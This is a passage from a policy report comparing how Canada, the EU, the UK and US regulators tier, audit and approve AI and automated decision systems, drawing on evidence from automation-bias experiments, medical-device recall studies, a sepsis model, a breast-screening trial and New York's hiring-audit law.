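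| IV | Very high, irreversible, permanent | At least two experts, in separate reports | Human | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* gives the figures for expert review and also recommends reviewers from outside the department. The government amended the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in June 2025. The rules on final decisions and higher approval are the same in an earlier version of the directive and in the draft amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

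Some duties apply at every level, including testing the system, monitoring its results and telling people how to challenge a decision. A model that scores disability benefit claims might get 95 of the 169 possible risk points, or 56 percent. That would put it at Level III, so an official would have to make each final decision.

As the stakes rise, the main changes are to the assessor and the human role in Canada's scheme, the kind of study in NICE's, and the strictness of the criteria in FDA's. None of the four schemes sets a numerical limit on the error rate for any tier.

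### Sharp jumps between tiers

The stakes of a decision rise gradually, but the requirements rise in steps. In Canada, a department can deduct 15 percent from its risk score if it gets at least 80 percent of the points for protective measures such as consultations and audit trails, which means 62 of 77. With 62 points, the benefits model's score falls from 95 to about 81, or 48 percent of the maximum, and the model drops from Level III to Level II. With 61 points, it stays at Level III and a human has to make the final decision, which Level II does not require.

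Adding up points can also place a system with very serious effects in too low a level. The questions about the decision and its impact are worth at most 60 of the 169 points, while those about data are worth 55. A system with the worst possible answers on decision and impact, and no other points, would score 36 percent and land in Level II. This is an extreme case, since such a system would probably score points elsewhere too. Aviation avoids the problem by grading software on the worst effect of a fault, and Canada could let a single very serious answer set a minimum level.

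The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know the answer to a question. A department that does not know how its system affects disabled people may therefore get a lower risk score than one that has found a problem. This is backwards, because ignorance about a system is a reason for caution. Expert reviewers are supposed to check the answers, but Level I systems have no expert review.

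The boundaries between NICE's tiers depend on features that may have little to do with danger. A symptom diary whose data stay with the user is in tier B. If it automatically sends the same data to a care team for later review, it moves to tier C and needs evidence of effectiveness. Researchers who used an earlier version of the tiers to sort 76 apps from the health service's library disagreed about where to place 34 of them, partly because the tier descriptions were ambiguous.

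Some jumps between tiers are unavoidable because certain requirements, such as a minister's signature, either apply or don't. These jumps do less harm if neighbouring tiers have otherwise similar requirements. In Canada, the requirements for expert review increase in small steps, but the human role changes completely between Levels II and III.

### Small harms to millions of people

These schemes classify systems mainly by what one wrong output can do to one person or group, and much less by how often it happens. Suppose a government system handles 5 million small refunds a year and wrongly rejects 1 percent of them. Each of the 50,000 people affected spends an hour getting the money back. The effect on each person is brief and reversible, which fits Level I, but together they lose the equivalent of about 28 years of full-time work every year.

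Whether that should put the system in a higher tier is debatable. Many people would say that no number of wasted hours is as bad as wrongly refusing a disabled person's pension. Moving the system to Level III would also require officials to make all 5 million decisions, which would take much more time than the errors waste.

High volume is a better reason to change how a system is tested and monitored than to change the human role. Spread over 5 million refunds, a $100,000 study costs 2 cents per refund, and a random sample of 1,000 cases can estimate a 1 percent error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. Canada's assessment tool takes a small step in this direction by suggesting that departments review their assessments more often if a system handles many cases or affects many people.

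### Does a human reviewer lower the stakes?

A system often faces lighter requirements if a human reviews its output. In FDA's drug framework, human review can reduce the model's influence. In the IMDRF matrix, describing stroke software as an "aid" to a doctor's diagnosis moves it from category IV to category III. UK data protection law, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*, treats a decision as solely automated only if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so adding a reviewer can change which rules apply. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, however, the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision.

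The lighter treatment makes sense only if reviewers catch the errors. IMDRF's 2014 document lists the user's ability to detect a wrong output among the things that affect patients' safety, but it is not one of the two factors that determine the category.

#### What happened in experiments

In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

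| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A lot | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists also rejected some correct suggestions. Somebody who accepted every suggestion would have been right on about 70 percent of the 40 images. By the figures in the table, the most experienced radiologists were right about 71 percent of the time and the least experienced about 62 percent.

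Jabbour and colleagues, also in 2023, measured a baseline without AI. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked about three possible causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, which for example tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline when clinicians also saw images of which parts of an X-ray the biased model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias. A real tool without explanations that performed like the good model in most cases and like the biased one in the rest would help clinicians overall only if the biased cases made up less than about a fifth of the total.

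Training is a common remedy, and Canada requires more of it at higher levels. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice from a language model, with errors planted in three of six cases. They scored 73 percent on diagnosis, while those whose advice had no planted errors scored 85 percent. The experiment had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it did not stop the planted errors from lowering the doctors' scores.

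The evidence that people place special trust in machines is mixed. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because reviewers who defer equally to people and machines can still miss the machine's mistakes.

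None of these tasks involved real patients or claimants, so the participants may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the errors were also unusually common, and a reviewer who sees one error in 1,000 cases has less reason to stay alert than a radiologist who sees 12 in 40.

#### How much credit to give

The reduction in risk depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If a system makes a harmful error in one case out of 1,000 and reviewers catch 46 percent of them, a harmful error still gets through in about one case out of 1,850. This reduction is useful but much smaller than the tenfold difference between neighbouring safety integrity levels in industry. The calculation leaves out any errors that reviewers add by overruling correct outputs.

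The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, recommends more formal and robust oversight for riskier processing. EDPS (2026) adds that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on its design and on how an organisation implements it. A regulator could therefore ask how many errors reviewers catch, and refuse to lower a system's tier if the only justification is that a reviewer exists.

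An agency could measure how well its officers catch the system's errors by adding cases with known errors to their ordinary work and correcting the results before they affect anyone. If officers caught 90 of 100 planted errors at their normal pace, the agency would have a good argument for lighter requirements elsewhere. If they caught only 20, it should treat the system almost as if it were deciding alone.

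## Who checks, and do systems that pass work in use?

An agency that plants errors to test its own officers is checking its own work. Most providers of high-risk AI in the EU will also check their own systems, because the AI Act seldom requires an outside check before a system goes on sale. Elsewhere, regulators, state-authorised private bodies and voluntary auditors do some of the checking. Studies of medical devices and hiring tools give some idea of how reliable their approval is.

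### What each checker sees, and who pays

| Checker | Example | What it can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | The loan model's developer | Everything the company has recorded | The provider |
| A private body authorised by the state | An EU notified body | The provider's documents and quality system, and sometimes the product | The provider, which usually chooses the body |
| The regulator | FDA | What the provider submits, plus what inspectors find | Taxpayers, and providers through fees |
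| A voluntary auditor | A firm that tests a new language model | Whatever the provider agrees to show | Usually the provider |

The provider knows its system best but has the least reason to look for faults. FDA knows less, but a manufacturer that dislikes its decision cannot take the device to another US regulator. The auditor in a voluntary audit is in the weakest position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers that show outsiders confidential information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

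A company's freedom to choose its auditor matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a system is not good enough, and each auditor has an independent 30 percent chance of missing the problem. A company that tries up to five auditors and publishes only a favourable report has an 83 percent chance of getting one.

The United States also lets accredited private reviewers review some devices in FDA's place. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices, of which 437 were eligible for private review. Manufacturers later recalled 5.5 percent of the eligible devices and 4.1 percent of the others, a gap that chance could easily explain. Eligibility also doesn't show who reviewed a device, so these figures can't settle whether private reviewers are more lenient.

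### What the AI Act leaves to the provider

The provider assesses its own system in seven of the eight areas in Annex III of the AI Act: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. The Act calls this internal control, and under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* no notified body takes part. The providers of the loan model and of software that helps officials assess asylum claims can therefore approve their own systems. The X-ray tool is a medical device, so it will almost certainly need assessment by a notified body.

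Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three parts of internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation for compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, and verifies that it developed the system as documented. If the provider of the loan model decides that a gap of 10 percentage points between ethnic groups is acceptable, it also confirms that this decision complies with the law.

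Biometrics, which includes facial recognition, is the eighth area. Its providers may use internal control only if they have followed harmonised standards or common specifications, and neither seemed to be available by early December 2026. Unless that changes before the requirements apply in December 2027, these providers will need a notified body. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Digital Omnibus amended Article 43 in July, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page still carries the earlier text, so some of these details may have changed.

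Assessment by a notified body would catch a provider whose tests were careless or whose figures were wrong. There is still a reasonable case for self-assessment, because the Act sets no limit on wrongful refusals, and a notified body could do little more than confirm that the provider had set its own limit and met it.

### A certificate for the organisation

Companies often advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The company pays a certification body to examine these arrangements and issue the certificate if they meet the standard.

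The certificate covers whether a provider assesses its risks, keeps records and follows its own procedures, but not how well its products perform. If one provider's X-ray tool misses 5 percent of cancers and another's misses 25 percent, both providers can hold the certificate. It is still useful because a company that investigates complaints properly is more likely to notice when its tool fails on a new make of X-ray machine. But a hospital that wants to know how many cancers the tool misses has to ask for test results.

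### Grading the audits

In most countries anyone can offer to audit AI. The UK government wants to turn this work into a profession. Its roadmap of September 2025 planned a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, and a list of the information companies should give them. The government intended these to prepare for certifying or registering individual auditors. The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. Certification could help buyers avoid incompetent auditors, but a voluntary scheme cannot force companies to give auditors access to their files.

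Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how far others can rely on their conclusions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and give their own very rough estimates of the costs.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
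| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, incident records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud and hidden systems | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | All models, training data and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

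The levels describe how confident the auditors can be, not how safe the company is, so a level 3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At level 1, auditors would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they would also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which could show whether it had reported only the favourable ones. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

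Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of such models and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered only level 1 achievable. They expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and the higher levels perhaps in 2027 if investment began soon. They also want an audit's findings to lapse when important assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to the model can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

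Some of them work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more demand for audits. But their proposal would also constrain those organisations through rules on financial ties and an official body to audit the auditors. A bigger limitation, at least for decisions about people, is that giving auditors more access does not settle what results they should accept. If the loan model's provider declares a 10-point gap between ethnic groups, even a level 4 audit could establish only whether that figure is correct.

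### What companies disclose about authorised medical AI

Nearly all the medical AI on the US market has passed a regulator's check, usually through the 510(k) route. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of FDA's decisions on 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023. They found how often the summaries reported each kind of evidence:

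| Evidence | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Design of the study | 53% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 24% |
| Assessment of bias between groups of patients | 9% |
| Effects on patients, such as survival | Under 1% |

Of the 368 summaries that gave a study design, only six (1.6 percent) reported a randomised trial. Lin and colleagues also found peer-reviewed journal articles on 39 percent of the devices. The share of devices with test data available online rose from 2 percent before 2021 to 28 percent afterwards, while the share with reported safety results fell from 37 to 13 percent.

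Ren and colleagues looked for clinical performance studies, which test a device in a clinical setting. They found one for 505 of 903 devices (56 percent) and none for 218 (24 percent), and the information was missing for the other 180. The 56 percent figure is higher than 39 percent, probably because a study can appear in FDA's documents without being published in a journal.

Manufacturers send FDA more evidence than it publishes, so a result missing from a public summary may still have been submitted. But hospitals have to choose between products using what is public. If the summary for an X-ray tool doesn't give its sensitivity, a hospital cannot tell from the summary what share of cancers the tool misses.

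### Recalls

In the United States, a recall can mean a correction, such as a software update, as well as removal from the market. Ren and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both counted recalls, as did Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*:

| Study | AI devices | Recalled | Recalls counted until |
|---|---|---|---|
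| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | November 2024 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | August 2024 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | November 2024 |

Half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study were recalled within 458 days of authorisation. Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls across 60 devices, with 43 percent occurring within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. That share somewhat exaggerates how early problems appear, because a device cleared in 2023 had no time for a late recall. Estimates that allow for this still show that first recalls were more common early on. About 3.4 percent of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with 3.1 percent over the next two years and 1.7 percent over the two years after that.

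#### Do devices with clinical studies do better?

Manufacturers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices for which Ren and colleagues found a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those for which they found none. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period.

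The gap in recall rates between devices with and without clinical studies may have other causes, so it is weaker evidence for requiring studies than it looks. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12 percent of devices that combine software with equipment and 2 percent of standalone software, so a comparison has to account for the type of device. After adjusting for device type and many other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one. The uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the difference between them. Clinical studies may well prevent recalls, but companies that run them may also be more careful in other ways.

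#### What a recall count leaves out

Many recalls have little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues' list includes a probe handle that could crack, grease that left marks on head scans, and a scanner loud enough to risk damaging patients' hearing. A single device accounts for 27 of the 113 recalls on the list. Other recalls concern wrong results, including one for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis and treatment. Lee and colleagues classified 109 of the 182 recalls they studied as diagnostic or measurement errors.

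More importantly, a fault leads to a recall only if somebody detects it. If the X-ray tool began to miss 20 percent of cancers instead of 10, nobody would recall it until someone compared its output with patients' later diagnoses. A manufacturer that makes this comparison every month could therefore have more recalls than one that never does. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But the companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

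The 5 or 6 percent of devices that were recalled is therefore not an estimate of how many work badly. Injury reports have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports, including 30 injuries and one death, but the reports concerned only 36 of the 691 devices. The other devices may have caused no harm, or their users may not have noticed or reported it.

### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted first and tested later

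Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts a 2021 test by outside researchers in which the model's AUC was only 0.63, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests.

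*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions several possible causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so some of the model's warnings may have come after the doctor had reached the same conclusion.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own patients' records, and its developers trained it on an international clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second, which did better at every site.

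The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alarm at 14 points out of 100, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At a setting of 14, the model would catch about 25 of the 41 cases in every 1,000 Michigan visits and raise about 160 false alarms. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would get fewer false alarms but miss more cases.

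These figures leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as cases without a warning, the share the model catches in time falls from 60 to about 42 percent.

A study of this kind measures how well scores predict sepsis, but not whether using them helps patients. The study may also overstate how accurate the predictions are. It counted a suspected infection when doctors ordered a laboratory culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. This would favour the new version, because its alerts were live during the study while the old version ran silently. The improvement is probably too large and consistent for this effect to explain all of it. Despite the improvement, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using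 the old version in August 2025.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software used a risk score to send each mammogram to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious findings for them (Lund University).

The main question was how many women would have an interval cancer, which is a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the answer in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The detection figures in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

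| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

The researchers designed the trial to rule out a 20 percent increase in interval cancers, a margin they set in advance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result was just inside the margin. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth.

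The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that screening found, which was 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 out of 6.76 without it. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Many of the others may have been found early, and without AI would have come to light after the trial's follow-up ended. Some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm, and finding them raises sensitivity without helping anyone. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

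This is still much better evidence than the sepsis study. Random assignment made the two groups alike, and the result includes whatever the radiologists did with the AI's output. But it covers one way of using AI in one country's screening programme, and a hospital elsewhere can't assume that the same settings will suit its patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of a Google system in England's health service. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the system found 54 percent of cancers, compared with 44 percent for the first human reader. Researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect patients' care, and had to recalibrate its threshold because the incoming data differed too much from the stored images.

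### Hiring audits that nobody can find

In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the bias audits and candidate notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which had taken effect five months earlier. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, or may give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have emailed the notice or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Some probably did an audit but decided not to publish it, or never did one. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, which the study calls "null compliance". The study can therefore count the employers that visibly comply, but not those that violate the law.

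Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80, the level below which a ratio usually raises concern. The tools may be that fair, but employers with worse results had a good reason not to publish them. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the fines, which reach $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The numbers stayed low. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 audit reports, covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had one.

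In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They have not shown that all 17 were violations, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences of opinion alone. The agency had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

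The agency also relied on complaints, which works poorly for this law because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. Even when people do complain, the agency may not hear about it. When state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.

The state's auditors compared published documents, so they did not establish how many employers had failed to publish a required audit. The agency has since agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. If it also does this with employers that have published nothing, it could begin to identify which of them needed an audit.

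## Should safety, efficacy and legality be tested separately?

A regulator that knows how much good and how much harm a system does still has to choose a rule for approving it. It can set separate hurdles for good and harm and require the system to pass both. It can use a net balance and approve any system that does more good than harm. Or it can use a balance with fixed limits, which also requires the harm to stay below a maximum.

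Suppose that a regulator could score benefit and harm on the same scale. It tolerates a harm of at most 3, and its separate hurdles also require a benefit of at least 2. The designs then disagree about these tools:

| Tool | Safety test only | Separate hurdles | Net balance | Balance with a harm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 10, harm 4 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Benefit 0, harm 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
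| Benefit 2, harm 3 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Benefit 1, harm 0 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Refusing the tool with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4 gives up a net gain of 6. The refusal is hard to defend if the same people receive both and would accept the exchange, but easier to defend if passengers get the benefit and pedestrians suffer the harm. Separate hurdles don't compare benefit with harm, so they also approve the tool with a benefit of 2 and a harm of 3, which leaves people worse off.

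Legality has to be a hurdle or a fixed limit, because discrimination law doesn't allow a system's benefits to offset unlawful discrimination. If the two were weighed against each other, a loan model's benefit of 10 could easily outweigh discrimination counted as a harm of 2. South Wales Police, for example, lost in court partly because the force had never checked its facial recognition software for bias, and good results would not have excused that.

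### What drug law gained and lost from an efficacy test

From 1938 to 1962, US drug law required proof of safety but not of efficacy. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking an antibacterial drug that a company had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it.

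Congress added the efficacy test in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The new law required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug had the effect they claimed. Thalidomide was an odd reason for this change, because it worked as a sedative and the FDA had already kept it off the American market under the safety test.

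Many drugs already on sale nevertheless failed the new test. FDA had outside experts review drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, when the law required evidence only of safety. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of the 3,443 products in the review, or about 31 percent, not effective. An ineffective drug may also harm patients if they take it instead of one that works.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the efficacy test had cost patients more than it saved them. The number of new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) had fallen from more than 40 a year before 1962 to about 16. Peltzman used the earlier trend to predict how many there would have been without the 1962 law, and put a value on the missing ones. To estimate how much money the law saved on useless drugs, he looked at whether doctors and expert buyers such as hospitals abandoned new drugs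 less often after 1962. The rate barely fell, so he concluded there had been little waste to prevent. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

The fall is too large for the removal of useless drugs to explain. If 31 percent of 40 drugs a year were useless and the test removed exactly those, about 28 would remain, not 16. (This is rough, because FDA's review covered all kinds of products and not only new ingredients.)

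But research was also becoming less productive in other countries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which at the time reviewed new drugs for safety but did not require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, regulation halved it. That is still a large loss, but Peltzman's method attributed too much of the decline to the law.

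Critics also questioned how Peltzman measured the benefits. His method assumes buyers find out fairly quickly which drugs work. If doctors can't tell, they keep prescribing a useless drug, and its sales look just like those of a good one. The 1,051 ineffective products suggest that doctors often couldn't tell. His method also leaves out the value of what later patients and doctors learned from the trials the law made companies run.

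The assumption that buyers learn is even weaker for AI, because hospitals and banks often don't discover their systems' mistakes. Testing may also delay AI less than it delays drugs, because a provider can run a finished model on stored X-rays in days, whereas drug trials take years. The difference is smaller if the regulator wants to know whether patients do better, because that requires a trial like the Swedish one in breast screening.

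### The case for asking whether AI works

In 2022 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that debates about AI policy usually take for granted that the systems do what their sellers claim, an assumption they called the fallacy of AI functionality. Their examples of failure include attempts at tasks that no system could do, such as identifying criminals from their faces, along with engineering mistakes, problems that appear only after release, and false or exaggerated claims.

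Assuming that a system works also distorts debates about rights. Suppose a city council is deciding whether to buy software that predicts which teenagers will commit crimes. If everyone accepts that it works, the council will debate how much privacy to give up for less crime. But if the software predicts no better than chance, the city would lose privacy and gain nothing, so the council can reject it without settling a difficult question of values.

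McNair and Price (2019), in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to be stricter with AI than with other medical devices. Regulators generally ask for less clinical evidence about devices than about drugs, partly because it is easier to predict how a device works and fails. Engineers can also design many devices from known principles and test them in a laboratory. McNair and Price point out that this is generally not true of clinical AI, because machine learning is a kind of observational study. A developer finds patterns in patients' records without necessarily knowing why they hold, so the patterns may not hold for other patients.

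Two research institutes have proposed FDA as a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute in London suggested in 2023 that developers of foundation models should have to pass approval gates and bear the burden of proof. The AI Now Institute in New York argued in 2024 that AI policy had neglected efficacy, and that FDA's power to keep products off the market is valuable partly because it makes companies produce information that would otherwise not exist.

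The point about information is convincing, since a company has little reason to run a study that could embarrass it unless it can't sell the product otherwise. But FDA's record on AI is weaker evidence for its approach than its record on drugs. It cleared most AI devices because they were equivalent to earlier ones, and most public summaries omit sensitivity. A new regulator with FDA's powers would also need a rule about which results companies must publish.

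### The case against an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined such proposals in 2024. They use "approval regulation" to mean a system in which a company must run experiments to get a government licence, and they think it fits the most advanced general-purpose models badly in several ways.

A language model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a molecule at a certain dose, but a language model changes when its developer updates it, when a customer trains it further, or when someone connects it to other software. It is also hard to know which harms to test for, because nobody has a full list of them or knows how likely each one is. Some harms can spread beyond the user, so trials on users alone would miss them. Several companies may also share the work of training, adapting and running a model,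 and a licence for one of them does not control the rest.

These are good objections to copying drug law for general-purpose models, and Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. The objections apply much less to the X-ray tool, which has one purpose, a known group of patients and a version that the provider can freeze. Its harms are also familiar, because radiologists have always missed some cancers.

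#### Small companies

An efficacy study costs about the same however many customers a company has. A €600,000 study comes to €600 per hospital for a company with 1,000 hospital customers, and €30,000 per hospital for a company with 20. This matters in medicine because small and medium-sized companies make up about 90 percent of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology firms, according to a legislative proposal published by the Council of the EU. The European Parliament's research service reports that the Commission originally estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost a company at most €10,000, and later explained that several of its cost estimates could be too low.

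A public body could help small companies without lowering standards. It could keep a large set of X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, hidden from developers, and test every company's tool on it for a small fee. Companies would save most of the cost of collecting data and could not choose images that suit their tools. The results would not show what happens when radiologists use the tool, so the riskiest products would still need a further study. But companies would know whether their tool works at all before paying for that study.

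#### Safety depends on benefit

Under the US definition of device safety, a regulator can't decide whether a product is safe without considering its benefits. This makes sense. Doctors accept chemotherapy that damages the immune system because it treats cancer, but they would not accept the same damage from a headache drug.

Although this rules out a strict sequence of independent tests, a regulator can still demand separate evidence of benefit. Suppose a provider claims a benefit of 10 for a tool whose harm is 4. The tool easily passes a net test, but if a study then finds that the real benefit is 2, the tool does more harm than good. A net test depends on accurate figures, and the benefit is the figure the provider has the most reason to exaggerate. The regulator should therefore require separate evidence of benefit and harm, even if it makes a single decision about both.

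### Can one process cover rights as well?

Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who study EU law, argue that the AI Act tries to protect rights with product safety tools that don't suit the task. Product safety law asks a manufacturer to check a product against technical requirements before sale. That works when engineers can describe and measure the danger, such as the temperature at which a toaster catches fire. But whether an AI system violates a right often depends on who uses it, on whom and why, so the manufacturer can't settle the question by testing the software. The same face scan may be justified to find an abducted child but not to find people with parking fines.

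Schnitzer and colleagues extracted 18 requirements from Article 9 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, and classified every one as a duty to run a process.

Defenders of a single process can point out that the tests for safety, efficacy and equality often need the same data. Suppose that the X-ray tool finds 93 percent of cancers in most patients but only 70 percent in an ethnic minority that has a tenth of all the cancers. Overall it finds

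$$0.9 \times 93 + 0.1 \times 70 = 90.7$$

percent. The tool therefore meets a requirement to find 90 percent, and its benefits may easily outweigh its harms. But the same study also shows that it serves one group much worse. Separate teams with separate studies would have collected the X-rays twice, and a team that looked only at the total would have missed the difference.

Chakraborty and Setty (2026), in *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act*, give a similar example, in which a tool misses skin cancer on darker skin because its training data are unrepresentative. They also argue that risks such as bias, opacity and loss of privacy don't fit traditional tests of safety and effectiveness. This is only partly true of bias, because a missed cancer is a medical harm whatever its cause. It is more clearly true of privacy, because a tool can invade patients' privacy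 even if it diagnoses them all correctly.

A good argument for testing safety, efficacy and legality together therefore doesn't justify a single verdict on all three. In the example, one study can produce both the 93 and 70 percent figures. Whether the average of 90.7 percent is good enough is a medical question, but that average can't settle the legal question of whether the gap between the two figures is lawful.

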